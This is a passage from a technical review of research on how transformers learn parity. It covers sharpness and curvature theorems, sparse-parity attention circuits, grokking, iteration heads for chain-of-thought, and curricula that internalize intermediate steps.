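*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) reports the closest match to the whole shortcut. Lintilhac and Shaikh trained networks of about 1,000 weights on weighted sums of parities, each over a few bits. In one network trained on a sum of three parities, two rows of the combined query-key matrix clearly picked out the bits of two of the parities, and the feed-forward layer's output rose and fell cyclically with its input. But the architecture passed only one number to the feed-forward layer, to make that layer's function easy to plot, and Lintilhac and Shaikh caution that "close matches like this are rare".

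*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) examines an unusual network trained on full parity, which applies a single layer with 64 heads repeatedly. The study compares hidden states four repetitions apart to look for a cycle. It also sorts the states into clusters and assigns a parity to each cluster, using 256 strings of alternating bits. These analyses describe the states the network passes through but don't identify which heads produce them.

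Patching could test the counting shortcut directly. Suppose a researcher copies the summing head's output from a string with 80 ones into a run on a string of the same length with 50. Both counts are even, so the copied output would change nothing in a network that passes on only the parity. In a network with a lookup table, the answer should become whatever the network gives for 80 ones, even if that answer is wrong.

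### Sensitivity to bits and sensitivity to weights

Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation that applies whatever algorithm the network uses. They prove that a transformer whose output is very sensitive to its input bits must also be very sensitive to its weights.

Because flipping one bit barely changes a head's output on most inputs, a parity network has to magnify the change in a later step. Large weights can do so, and so can layer normalization when it divides by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin define a blowup for each input by taking the largest normalization factor in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying the results across layers. For a network with $H$ heads per layer that computes a function $f$ on $n$ bits,

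$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity of } f}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the sizes of the weights and embeddings. For parity, the first term on the right is $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so either the weights or the blowup must grow with length. For majority, whose average sensitivity is about $\sqrt n$, the term shrinks and neither has to grow.

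A large blowup is fragile because it requires a vector whose entries are almost equal. A small random change to the weights that produce the vector will usually spread the entries apart, which raises the standard deviation and sharply reduces the magnification. The network then computes a function much less sensitive than parity, and such a function must differ from parity on many inputs.

To measure this effect, Hahn and Rofin use average direction sharpness. Write $T_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ (leaving out the position vectors), and $\Delta$ for a change of size $\rho$ in a random direction. The sharpness is the average squared change in the output,

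$$S_{\rho,n}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

For a network with outputs of +1 and −1, $L$ layers and vectors of length $d>12L$, their theorem gives

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The liminf is the lowest level a quantity keeps returning to as $n$ grows, and the last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. Parity has average sensitivity $n$, so the right-hand side is close to 1. An average squared change of 1 is as bad as replacing every answer with 0, the value halfway between the two possible answers. Because of the order of the limits, even a tiny change to the weights will, on average, do this much damage on long enough strings. For majority, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the theorem doesn't imply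 this fragility.

The theorem explains why a network can generalize poorly to longer strings even if training brings it very close to a network that is correct at every length. Unless the weights match exactly, the remaining difference will cause failures on long enough strings. The theorem doesn't give the length at which these failures begin, and it describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. It covers networks without causal masking. It also assumes layer normalization and position vectors of bounded size, so it doesn't cover the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which uses tenth powers of the position.

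### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on networks with two layers, two heads and vectors of length 128. They trained separate networks for each length from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random seeds per length, and discarded the runs that did not converge. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed.

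| Function | Change in sharpness per additional bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the bits | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

Sharpness grew about 28 times faster for parity than for majority, and barely changed for the other two functions. By about 30 bits, sharpness for parity was close to 1, the theoretical limit for long strings. Its exact value also depends on the amount of noise, so the difference between functions is better evidence for the theory than the match with the limit.

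In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss stayed high and then dropped suddenly. At the same point, sharpness rose dramatically and blowup made a small jump. Afterwards, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrank the weights while blowup grew exponentially. This is the trade-off in the first inequality, since a network with smaller weights needs more magnification from layer normalization to remain as sensitive.

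Hahn and Rofin also tested how networks handle strings missing from their training data. They drew random functions on 10 bits and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New networks trained to reproduce the learned functions were also less sharp than networks trained on the originals. A transformer trained on only part of a parity table is therefore likely to fill in the rest with something less sensitive than parity.

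When the network uses a scratchpad, writing the parity of each prefix as a token, each new token depends only on the previous one and on one input bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays bounded, and the theorem no longer implies that the network must be sharp. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low in such a network even at around 300 bits.

### Curvature of the counting shortcut

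Lintilhac and Shaikh calculate an upper limit for one network, whereas Hahn and Rofin give a lower limit that applies to many. The network has two single-head attention layers with a feed-forward layer between them. The first head averages the relevant bits, and the feed-forward layer converts each possible average into a parity, much as in the counting shortcut. If the target function needs several parities, the second head adds them up.

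They measure curvature by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. For a squared loss $(T-f)^2$, where $T$ is the network's output and $f$ the correct answer,

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 (T-f)^2 = 2\|\nabla T\|^2 + 2(T-f)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 T.$$

The second term vanishes when the network is exactly right, so the curvature depends only on how fast the output changes with the weights. For a sum of $\omega$ parities over $D$ bits each, Lintilhac and Shaikh show that the curvature is at most of order $\omega D^3$. Full parity on $n$ bits has $\omega=1$ and $D=n$, so the bound is of order $n^3$. Part of the growth comes from the averaging, because counts that differ by one produce averages $1/D$ apart. The feed-forward layer's output must change from 0 to 1 over that gap, so its slope must reach at least $D$. The weights also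 get larger as $D$ increases.

From this they derive an upper limit on the error on new data for any network that fits the training data with weights and curvature no larger than those of their construction. This assumption was reasonable in their experiments, where trained networks had about one hundredth of the construction's curvature and weight size. But the experiments went only up to $D=5$, the highest degree at which training converged, and training at that degree took many times longer than at lower ones. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with $D$, as their formula predicts.

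For full parity, the upper limit on the error grows exponentially with length if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the intermediate parities. This suggests that one-pass training must fail but doesn't prove it, because the true error may be far below the upper limit. The evidence that one-pass solutions are fragile comes from Hahn and Rofin's lower limit and from the failed training runs.

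### A simple program that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues asked whether a different training objective would favour an algorithm that works on longer strings. They used description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the network's weights plus the number needed to transmit the training answers to someone who already has the network. The total is small only if the network exploits regularities in the data. Under their measure, weights take few bits to describe if they cluster around a few repeated values.

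A network trained on this objective might fail because a bad solution scores best on it or because training missed a better one. To tell these apart, Shaw and colleagues used ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to build a good solution for comparison. Their program keeps a running parity bit and moves through the string from right to left, one position per layer, flipping the bit at every 1. It needs at least as many layers as there are bits, so they used 42 layers for strings of up to 40 bits.

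The compiled weights would not have worked with layer normalization, so Shaw and colleagues replaced it with tanh, a function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. They scaled up the weights to push its outputs towards −1 or 1, where small errors make little difference, so the network tolerates some noise in its weights. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which concerns networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the strings get longer.

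All the networks trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits. The table gives their accuracy on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for weights | Bits for answers | Accuracy on trained lengths | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
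| ALTA program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The sequential program scores far better on the objective because its description is more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights. The randomly initialized network did not compress the data at all, since 100,000 yes-or-no answers take only 100,000 bits to send directly. The problem is therefore in the search for weights, at least for the optimizers that Shaw and colleagues tried. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for the results above. Plain stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data much worse and scored 49.6% on the longer strings.

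The perfect score holds only up to a certain string length, because the program handles one bit per layer. A 42-layer version can't compute the parity of a 100-bit string. Like the counting shortcut, the program needs a larger network for longer strings, but it fails only when it runs out of layers, not when the count is unfamiliar.

Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed search in a much smaller network, which had two feed-forward layers and no attention and only had to copy four bits. Training from random weights again produced a solution with a far longer description than the hand-set one. The hand-set weights formed several tight clusters, which can be described briefly, but during training the description scheme's clusters had merged into a single broad one.

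## Sparse parity: heads that find the relevant bits

Training succeeds much more often when only a few bits matter. In one set of runs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), more than 75 of 100 small transformers learned the parity of 4 relevant bits among 40. These networks have to learn which positions matter and how to combine their bits. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-layer design in which the QK circuit selects the relevant positions, the OV circuit copies their bits to one place, and the feed-forward layer computes the function.

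### Selecting, copying and combining

Suppose bits 2, 5 and 7 of an eight-bit string are relevant, and a CLS token before the string collects the answer. The CLS query gives positions 2, 5 and 7 a score of 5 and every other position a score of 0, regardless of the bits' values. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4 and 1, so each relevant position gets 148.4/451.2 = 0.329 of the attention, and each of the other six tokens gets 0.002. The OV circuit assigns a value of 1 to a one and a value of 0 to a zero or CLS.

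The head's output $u$ is then close to one third of the number of relevant ones. Three ReLU units can turn it into a parity:

$$f(u)=3\max(0,u)-6\max\!\big(0,u-\tfrac13\big)+6\max\!\big(0,u-\tfrac23\big).$$

The function $f(u)$ rises to 1 at $u = 1/3$, falls to 0 at $u = 2/3$ and rises to 1 again at $u = 1$. The network outputs "odd" when $f(u)$ exceeds 0.5.

| Input | Bits 2, 5 and 7 | Head's output | $f(u)$ | Answer |
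|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101000 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.660 | 0.02 | Even |
| 01101010 (bit 7 flipped) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.989 | 0.97 | Odd |
| 01101001 (bit 8 flipped) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.662 | 0.01 | Even |
| 01100000 (bit 5 flipped) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.331 | 0.99 | Odd |

The QK table here depends only on position and the OV table only on the token, so their roles are more cleanly separated than in any of the XOR circuits. Because the attention weights don't depend on the bits, the head is linear in the bits, and the feed-forward layer has to do all the non-linear computation.

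Irrelevant bits slightly affect the output. The totals stay distinct only if the irrelevant bits together weigh less than a single relevant bit, which requires $e^s > n-k$ for a score of $s$. With 3 relevant bits among 40, a score above 3.6 is enough. With 3 among 1,000, the score only has to exceed 6.9, so a modest increase in score lets a head handle many more irrelevant bits.

The design also works with three heads that each select one position and write to separate entries of the residual stream. The feed-forward layer then receives each bit individually and can compute any function of the three. A single total is enough only for functions that ignore the order of the bits, such as parity.

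In the three-head version, replacing one head's output with a constant stops the answer from depending on that head's bit (apart from the leak). Accuracy falls to 50% whatever the constant is, which is unusual for ablation. It would also fall to 50% if the head carried all three bits, but patching can distinguish the two cases. If a head carries only bit 5, copying in its output from a run on a string that differs only in bit 5 should reverse the answer, and copying it from a run on one that differs only in bit 2 should change nothing.

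### A flat stretch, then a sudden drop

In principle, 30 random examples are enough to identify the relevant bits. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 positions out of 40. A wrong choice agrees with each example half the time, so the probability that it agrees with all 30 is about one in a billion, and the examples will almost certainly rule out every wrong choice. Finding the right choice is computationally hard because a choice that includes only some of the relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance.

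Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with 16 heads on sparse parities with 3 relevant bits. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. This fits the select-copy-combine account but doesn't test it, because a training curve doesn't show which head attends where. Their published attention map comes from a one-head network trained on a different function, the AND of the relevant bits. AND is much easier to learn piece by piece than parity, because each relevant bit gives a signal by itself, while in parity no single bit does. With three relevant bits, the AND is 1 for a quarter of the strings in which a given relevant bit is 1, and for none in which it is 0.

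Barak, Edelman and colleagues then studied the plateau across many architectures in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained a single-layer transformer with Adam on fresh random strings at every step. With batches of at least 16 strings and the best learning rate, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for every combination of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant ones. Almost every architecture showed the same long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error.

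Training does not appear to find the right set of bits by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first step as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw none that did in a million runs. How long a run took to succeed also depended much more on the starting weights than on which random strings the network saw.

Their alternative explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant bits from the first step. Edelman, in *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, a talk on both papers, shows this for a single ReLU unit, and the calculation is short enough to do for eight bits. Write −1 for a one and +1 for a zero, so that the answer $y$ is the product of the three relevant bits. Let the unit start with a weight of 1 on every bit and a threshold of 3, which makes it active only when at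 least six of the eight inputs are +1. That happens for 37 of the 256 strings. If training rewards agreement between the unit's output and $y$, the first step changes weight $i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{256}\sum_{\text{active } x} y\,x_i.$$

For a relevant bit, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other two relevant bits, because $x_i^2=1$. These products add up to 9 over the 37 strings. For an irrelevant bit, $y\,x_i$ is a product of four different bits, and the sum is −3. The step therefore raises the three relevant weights and lowers the other five. (Edelman's unit has no threshold, which works when the number of relevant bits is even.)

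Barak and colleagues call this kind of difference in size between the two sums a Fourier gap. They prove that with large enough batches, the first step contains enough information to pick out the relevant bits. With small batches, the weights follow a random walk with a slight bias in the right direction. Edelman calls a quantity a "hidden progress measure" if it is computed from the state of training, improves continuously, and predicts when the network will succeed.

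This progress is hard to see in the accuracy because the bits are useful only in combination. Suppose a network multiplies three weighted sums of the bits, one for each relevant bit. If each sum has a correlation of 0.1 with its own bit, the product has a correlation of about 0.001 with the answer. Tripling all three correlations to 0.3 raises that to only 0.027, but at 0.9 each it reaches 0.73. Barak and colleagues prove that a simplified network of this kind has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of its training.

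Their theorems cover this product network and ordinary two-layer feed-forward networks, neither of which has attention. For transformers, the evidence is that the training curves look similar. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) connects sudden learning to attention that concentrates on a few tokens, but in a linear-regression task.

An experiment in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) comes closer to separating selection from combination. A three-head transformer whose output was fixed as the negative product of the heads' outputs quickly found the 3 relevant bits among 40 or 100. A six-head transformer that also had to learn its feed-forward layer was much less reliable, and converged only with the largest embeddings tried. The networks differ in more than one respect, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that heads find the relevant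 positions easily when the combining step is already fixed, and that much of the difficulty lies in learning both steps together.

### Before and after generalization

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a transformer during training on a task with 3 relevant bits among 40. The network follows the design of Barak and colleagues, with one layer, 128 heads with 8-dimensional queries and keys, a feed-forward layer of 1,024 units and no layer normalization. Only the CLS token attends to other positions.

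They trained it on a fixed set of 1,000 strings to produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs near chance on new data until much later. They then divided the network into an encoder, which produces the final vector at the CLS token, and a read-out, which is the last matrix and turns that vector into logits.

The encoder was tracked by its critical dimension, which is computed by projecting the final vectors for odd and even strings onto a few random directions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions needed for a flat boundary to separate the two groups at least half the time, so a smaller number means that the encoder has pulled them further apart. The read-out was tracked by how well similarities between final vectors match similarities between labels. Under simplifying assumptions, this alignment gives the speed at which a new linear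 read-out would start to learn from the frozen encoder.

The study also covered modular addition and the composition of permutations, and compared transformers with feed-forward networks. In every case the critical dimension began to fall before accuracy on new data began to rise. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training strings, and 5% to 50% on test strings, happened in that early period. Alignment was higher on training strings than on test strings. This gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data and before it began to generalize, and then it shrank. Chou and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns slowly from early on, while the read-out adapts more quickly to the training examples.

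The first half of that conclusion seems better supported than the second. The alignment measure uses only the encoder's vectors and the labels, so it describes what a fresh read-out would learn first. The network's own read-out may have behaved differently. The evidence for sparse parity is weak because the transformer grokked in only one of three runs.

Chou and colleagues also compared how the two groups of vectors were arranged and found that transformers and feed-forward networks changed in opposite ways as they learned. They suggest that the architectures reach the same answers through different mechanisms. The main text and the appendix give conflicting accounts of whether one of the measured changes makes the groups easier or harder to separate, so it's hard to say more.

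These measurements don't identify what any individual head does. The critical dimension would fall whether three heads each selected one bit or all 128 heads each contributed a little information about every bit. But this network is unusually easy to analyze. The CLS query is the same for every input and there is no layer normalization, so 81 scores describe where each head attends, with two for each of the 40 positions (one per bit value) and one for CLS. That makes 10,368 scores for all 128 heads. If the select-copy-combine account is right, some heads should give high scores to relevant positions regardless of the bit there. A researcher could then ablate together all the heads that favour one position, since several probably have the same function.

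The clearest sign that a trained network selects the relevant bits is still the query-key matrix that Lintilhac and Shaikh described. That evidence came from reading the weights, not from ablating heads.

### Competing subnetworks without heads

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes grokking on sparse parity in more detail, but for a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no attention. Merrill and colleagues found that a dense subnetwork, spread over many hidden units, dominates the predictions at first and generalizes poorly. During the transition, the weights of a small group of units grow rapidly while those of the other units slowly shrink. This sparse subnetwork, which generalizes, then dominates the predictions.

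The "circuits" of the title are therefore sets of hidden units. Each unit receives all the input bits directly, and its first-layer weights select among them, as a QK circuit would in a transformer. The result makes it plausible that a transformer also contains a memorizing part and a generalizing part during grokking, but it can't show whether the two parts would occupy different heads, share the same heads or differ only in the feed-forward layer.

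Researchers also haven't settled why the sparse subnetwork comes to dominate. A common explanation is that weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights. But Chou and colleagues point to an experiment on modular addition in which a network grokked without weight decay while its weights grew. They also object that Merrill and colleagues observe the change in sparsity without explaining why generalization comes late.

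### Why a few relevant bits are easier

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compares full and sparse parity by training two-layer transformers on 15,000 examples, half labelled with the full parity and half with the parity of 4 relevant bits. On new strings, the transformers scored nearly 100% on the sparse half and 50% on the full half. Their training accuracy settled at about 75%, as expected if they had learned the sparse half and were guessing on the other.

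Part of the reason is that the feed-forward layer has a simpler function to compute. Once attention has isolated 4 relevant bits, their average takes one of five values, spaced a quarter apart, and even the rarest values, 0 and 1, each occur on average in one of every 16 random strings. For full parity on 40 bits, a zigzag like $f(u)$ needs 39 bends instead of 3, and some counts of ones are too rare to appear in training.

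Average sensitivity gives a more general reason. The parity of $k$ fixed bits has average sensitivity $k$ however long the string is, because flipping an irrelevant bit doesn't change the parity. Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness depends on average sensitivity divided by length. For sparse parity, this ratio approaches zero as the number of irrelevant bits grows, so their theorem doesn't imply that a sparse-parity network needs the fragile solutions that full parity requires.

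The advantage lasts only while $k$ is small. Known lower bounds imply that the number of training steps gradient descent needs under a constant level of noise grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. Among 40 bits there are 91,390 possible sets of 4, but about 848 million sets of 10. Writing out intermediate reasoning steps can change this scaling. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) analyses transformers that do this and learn which bits are relevant in their attention layer.

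## Parity computed one step at a time

Parity becomes much easier if a model may write intermediate results before its answer, a method known as chain of thought. The obvious results to write are the running parities,

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\oplus x_t, \qquad s_0=0,$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th bit. Each new token is the XOR of the last written token and one input bit, and the final token is the answer.

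A feed-forward layer can easily compute XOR. The harder part is finding the right input bit, which changes at every step.

### Finding the next bit

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, describe a two-layer circuit for this lookup and report that it appears in trained transformers. The sequence starts with a token that names the task, followed by $L$ bits and an end-of-input token. The model then writes $s_1$ to $s_L$. Leaving the task token aside, bit $t$ is at position $t$ and the end-of-input token is at position $L+1$. When the model is about to write $s_t$, the last token is $s_{t-1}$, at position $L+t$. (At the first step, the end-of-input token stands for the initial state, 0.)

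The bit it needs is therefore always $L$ positions back. Since $L$ varies from string to string, the network first has to find where the input ended.

| Component | Where it attends (QK) | What it adds (OV or feed-forward) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 head | To the end-of-input token | That token's position, $L+1$ |
| Layer 1 feed-forward | – | The position of the next bit, $(L+t)-(L+1)+1=t$ |
| Layer 2 head | To position $t$ | The bit $x_t$ |
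| Layer 2 feed-forward | – | The new state, $s_{t-1}\oplus x_t$ |

The model doesn't need an attention head to fetch the running state $s_{t-1}$, because that state is the current token and is already in the residual stream. For the input 1011, the end-of-input token is at position 5 and the steps are as follows.

| Step | Current position and token | Position of the next bit | Bit found | Token written |
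|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, end of input | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 6, "1" | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |
| 3 | 7, "1" | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| 4 | 8, "0" | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |

Despite its name, the iteration head consists of two heads and the feed-forward layer between them. Only the last feed-forward layer is specific to parity. If that layer applied a different update rule, the same lookup would work for any task that updates a state one input at a time.

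### Evidence from attention maps and ablation

Cabannes and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of length 128 on strings of 1 to 32 bits. The trained models' attention maps for 29-bit strings match the circuit. Every position from the end-of-input token onwards attends to that token in the first layer and to the bit it needs in the second.

For a given length, the attention maps barely changed from one string to another, so the heads must attend by position, regardless of the bits' values. Attention with fixed weights is linear, so the heads can't compute the XOR. The second feed-forward layer must compute it, because that is where the state and the new bit first come together.

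A fine-tuning experiment supports this division of labour. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy its input, then trained only its second feed-forward layer on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs, using attention it had learned from copying, which involves no XOR. A network trained on parity from the start may separate these roles less cleanly. In other settings, the second feed-forward layer, the second head's OV matrices and the unembedding together implemented the update rule.

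A "peakiness" score detects the pattern automatically. An attention weight counts as peaky if it exceeds 50%, and the score is the average number of peaky weights in the places the circuit predicts. A head that puts 51% of its attention on the right bit gets the same score as one that puts 99% there, so a high score doesn't show whether the remaining attention matters.

In their ablations, Cabannes and colleagues imposed the ideal attention maps and set all other attention weights to zero, and accuracy remained perfect. Removing either the first head's attention to the end-of-input token or the second head's attention to bit $t$ reduced accuracy to near chance. The two attention patterns are therefore together sufficient, and each is necessary, in these networks. The first result also suggests that the running state comes from the last written token, because earlier bits can hardly reach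 the answer any other way when the other attention weights are zero. Changing one written token partway through a run would test this more directly, since it should reverse every later result.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It used activation patching on a transformer that writes out its state while tracking permutations of five objects, and found that the circuit at each step consisted mainly of feed-forward layers, with little effect from attention heads. The two findings may still be compatible. If two prompts differ only in the last written state, for example, a head that fetches the next input has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

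### Other circuits and transfer between tasks

The iteration head is one of several solutions. The first head nearly always learned to find the end-of-input token, but the second varied more, especially when the vectors were short. The subtraction is probably the cause, because with up to 32 bits the first feed-forward layer has to turn each of 528 combinations of $L$ and $t$ into a query for the right position.

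Some networks made this easier by halving the number of targets. While processing the input, the first head copied each token to the next position, so every position held two inputs and the second head needed to attend only to every other position. Cabannes and colleagues saw this on a second task, in which the network multiplies the state by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11.

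Networks found more alternative solutions for parity than for that task. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct running parities, though it can't contain an iteration head, which needs two layers. With vectors of length 32 and strings of up to 32 bits, networks that answered directly outperformed those that wrote out the steps. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, which seems to be harder to learn than adding up 32 bits.

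Parity was also slower to learn, but transfer helped. On strings of up to 16 inputs, training on parity alone took about 1,000 epochs. Networks that first trained on the multiplication task for 200 epochs had formed the iteration head by the time they switched to parity, which they then solved in fewer than 30 further epochs. These results are averages over 100 runs.

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the multiplication task is easier because the order of its inputs matters. Starting from 0, the inputs 3 then 5 give 1 and then 6, while 5 then 3 give 1 and then 4. A network can hardly solve the task without processing the inputs in order. Many procedures can compute parity, and they may pull the weights in different directions early in training. The peakiness score varied widely between parity runs, as this explanation predicts, but Cabannes and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

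### Parity on a tree

A model can also compute parity by writing the results of a tree of steps instead of running parities. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) put the relevant bits at the bottom of the tree, and each node above them is the parity of the two nodes directly below it. With $k$ relevant bits, the model writes $k-1$ results.

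Their model has one layer and one head. Only its attention scores are trainable, and they depend only on position. Here −1 stands for a one and +1 for a zero. If the head divides its attention equally between two tokens $a$ and $b$, it outputs $(a+b)/2$, which is 0 when they differ and ±1 when they agree. A fixed function $\phi$, with $\phi(0)=-1$ and $\phi(\pm1)=1$, turns this average into the product $ab$, which is their XOR. On 1011, the first pair (10) averages 0 and gives −1 (odd), and the second pair (11) averages −1 and gives +1 (even). These two results average 0, so the final answer is −1, or odd.

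Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient step can train the head to attend to the two tokens each node is computed from, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits. The proof assumes teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own. The product of a node's value and its two children's values is always +1, while its product with any other pair averages roughly zero, so the first gradient step shifts attention toward the children.

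They also trained models for longer, with small steps, on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits. A model trained only on the final answer never did better than guessing, while one trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model received the correct intermediate results as targets but had to build on its own outputs. It improved on the intermediate results but not on the final answer, because errors low in the tree affect every result above them. They fixed this by blocking the higher levels until the lower ones gave informative outputs.

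### Removing the written steps

Writing out the steps makes parity learnable but slows every answer. Two papers from 2026 describe training a network with the steps and then gradually removing them, so that it ends up answering in one pass.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, start from running parities over the relevant bits and remove them one at a time, beginning with the first. After each removal, the output at the last input bit has to supply the next running parity directly. In their simplified one-layer model, that output is

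$$\sigma\Big(\sum_j W_j x_j\Big),$$

where the weights $W_j$ depend only on position and $\sigma$ is a zigzag that equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones. They prove that each phase of training changes one weight from 0 to −1. If all four bits of 1011 are relevant, the phases go as follows.

| Phase | Weights on the four bits | Sum on 1011 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 |
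| 2 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 1 |

The outputs are the running parities of 1011, one per phase. Each phase is easy because the network already computes the previous parity correctly and only has to find one more bit. The zigzag is a straight line between neighbouring integers, so finding that bit amounts to ordinary linear regression.

By the end of training, however, the network has replaced its sequential computation of running parities with a parallel algorithm. It counts the relevant 1s and checks whether the total is odd. This is the counting shortcut of Liu and colleagues, with a periodic function in place of a lookup table.

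Tsilivis and colleagues also trained this model on 20-bit strings with 9 relevant bits. In the theorem, the weights are rounded to whole numbers after each phase, but the experiment skipped the rounding and moved to the next phase whenever the loss fell below a threshold. Over successive phases, the attention weights concentrated on the relevant positions until they selected the hidden set. Attention in this model doesn't depend on the bit values, so one matrix describes it for every string.

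The simplifications matter a good deal. Without softmax, the weights needn't be positive or sum to 1, so the head can return a true count instead of the average an ordinary head returns. The value matrix is fixed. Most importantly, the zigzag already computes parity from a count. An ordinary feed-forward layer has to learn this step, and it tends to fail on unfamiliar counts.

The same failure appeared when Tsilivis and colleagues applied the same curriculum to transformers with trainable feed-forward layers. The tasks included keeping a running total modulo $n$, which is parity when $n=2$. Many networks learned to answer directly, some with only one layer, but they could succeed on ordinary test strings and still fail on strings with unusually high or low totals. Networks that wrote out every step handled both. Extra layers helped direct-answer networks with these unusual strings for parity,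 but not for totals modulo 3 or 5. Tsilivis and colleagues think the fixed zigzag is the main reason their theorem shows no such weakness.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, use the tree instead and remove one whole level at each stage. They replace the removed results with zeros, which leaves those positions free for the network to use. They trained a four-layer network on 30-bit strings with 16 relevant bits. The loss jumped after each removal, then quickly fell. After four stages of 500 steps, the network reached 100% accuracy on new strings.

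In the final attention maps, each layer handles one level of the tree, and each node's position attends almost entirely to its two children. The first layer combines the 16 relevant bits into 8 parities, and the later layers reduce these to 4, 2 and 1.

The design set much of this in advance. Fixed gates allow each layer to write at only one level of the tree, and a special mask hides tokens at the same or higher levels. The value matrices are also fixed, and the function $-\cos(\pi u)$ turns the average of two tokens into their XOR, as Kim and Suzuki's $\phi$ does. Training had to find the right pair of positions for each node, and the maps show that it did, but they can't show that an ordinary transformer would assign one level to each layer.

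The two papers use similar curricula to teach the same function, but their models learn different algorithms. The network of Huang and colleagues stores the intermediate parities in the residual stream, so changing one of them should reverse the answer. The one-layer model of Tsilivis and colleagues has no stored intermediate parities, so the same test can't be run on it.

### One layer used many times

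A looped transformer can also take many steps without writing any of them out. It applies the same layer repeatedly, and the residual stream carries the results from one loop to the next. This seems to suit parity, whose natural algorithm, according to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), is a running XOR over $n$ steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) introduced a training method for such models in which the number of loops depends on the input and only the final answer affects the loss. The method generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives it was compared with.

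Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, give reasons to doubt that each loop adds one bit to a running XOR. They trained three networks, each with a single layer of 64 heads, on strings of 1 to 20 bits. The networks used causal masking and had no position vectors. For a string of $n$ bits, they read the answer after $n$ loops, at a separator token following the bits.

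On a string of $n$ ones, such a network can't process the bits one by one. Bhattamishra and colleagues' argument about identical vectors applies however many times the layer repeats, so the network can't single out the next 1 in any loop. It could still compute the parity by flipping a value once per loop, which would give the correct answer after $n$ loops.

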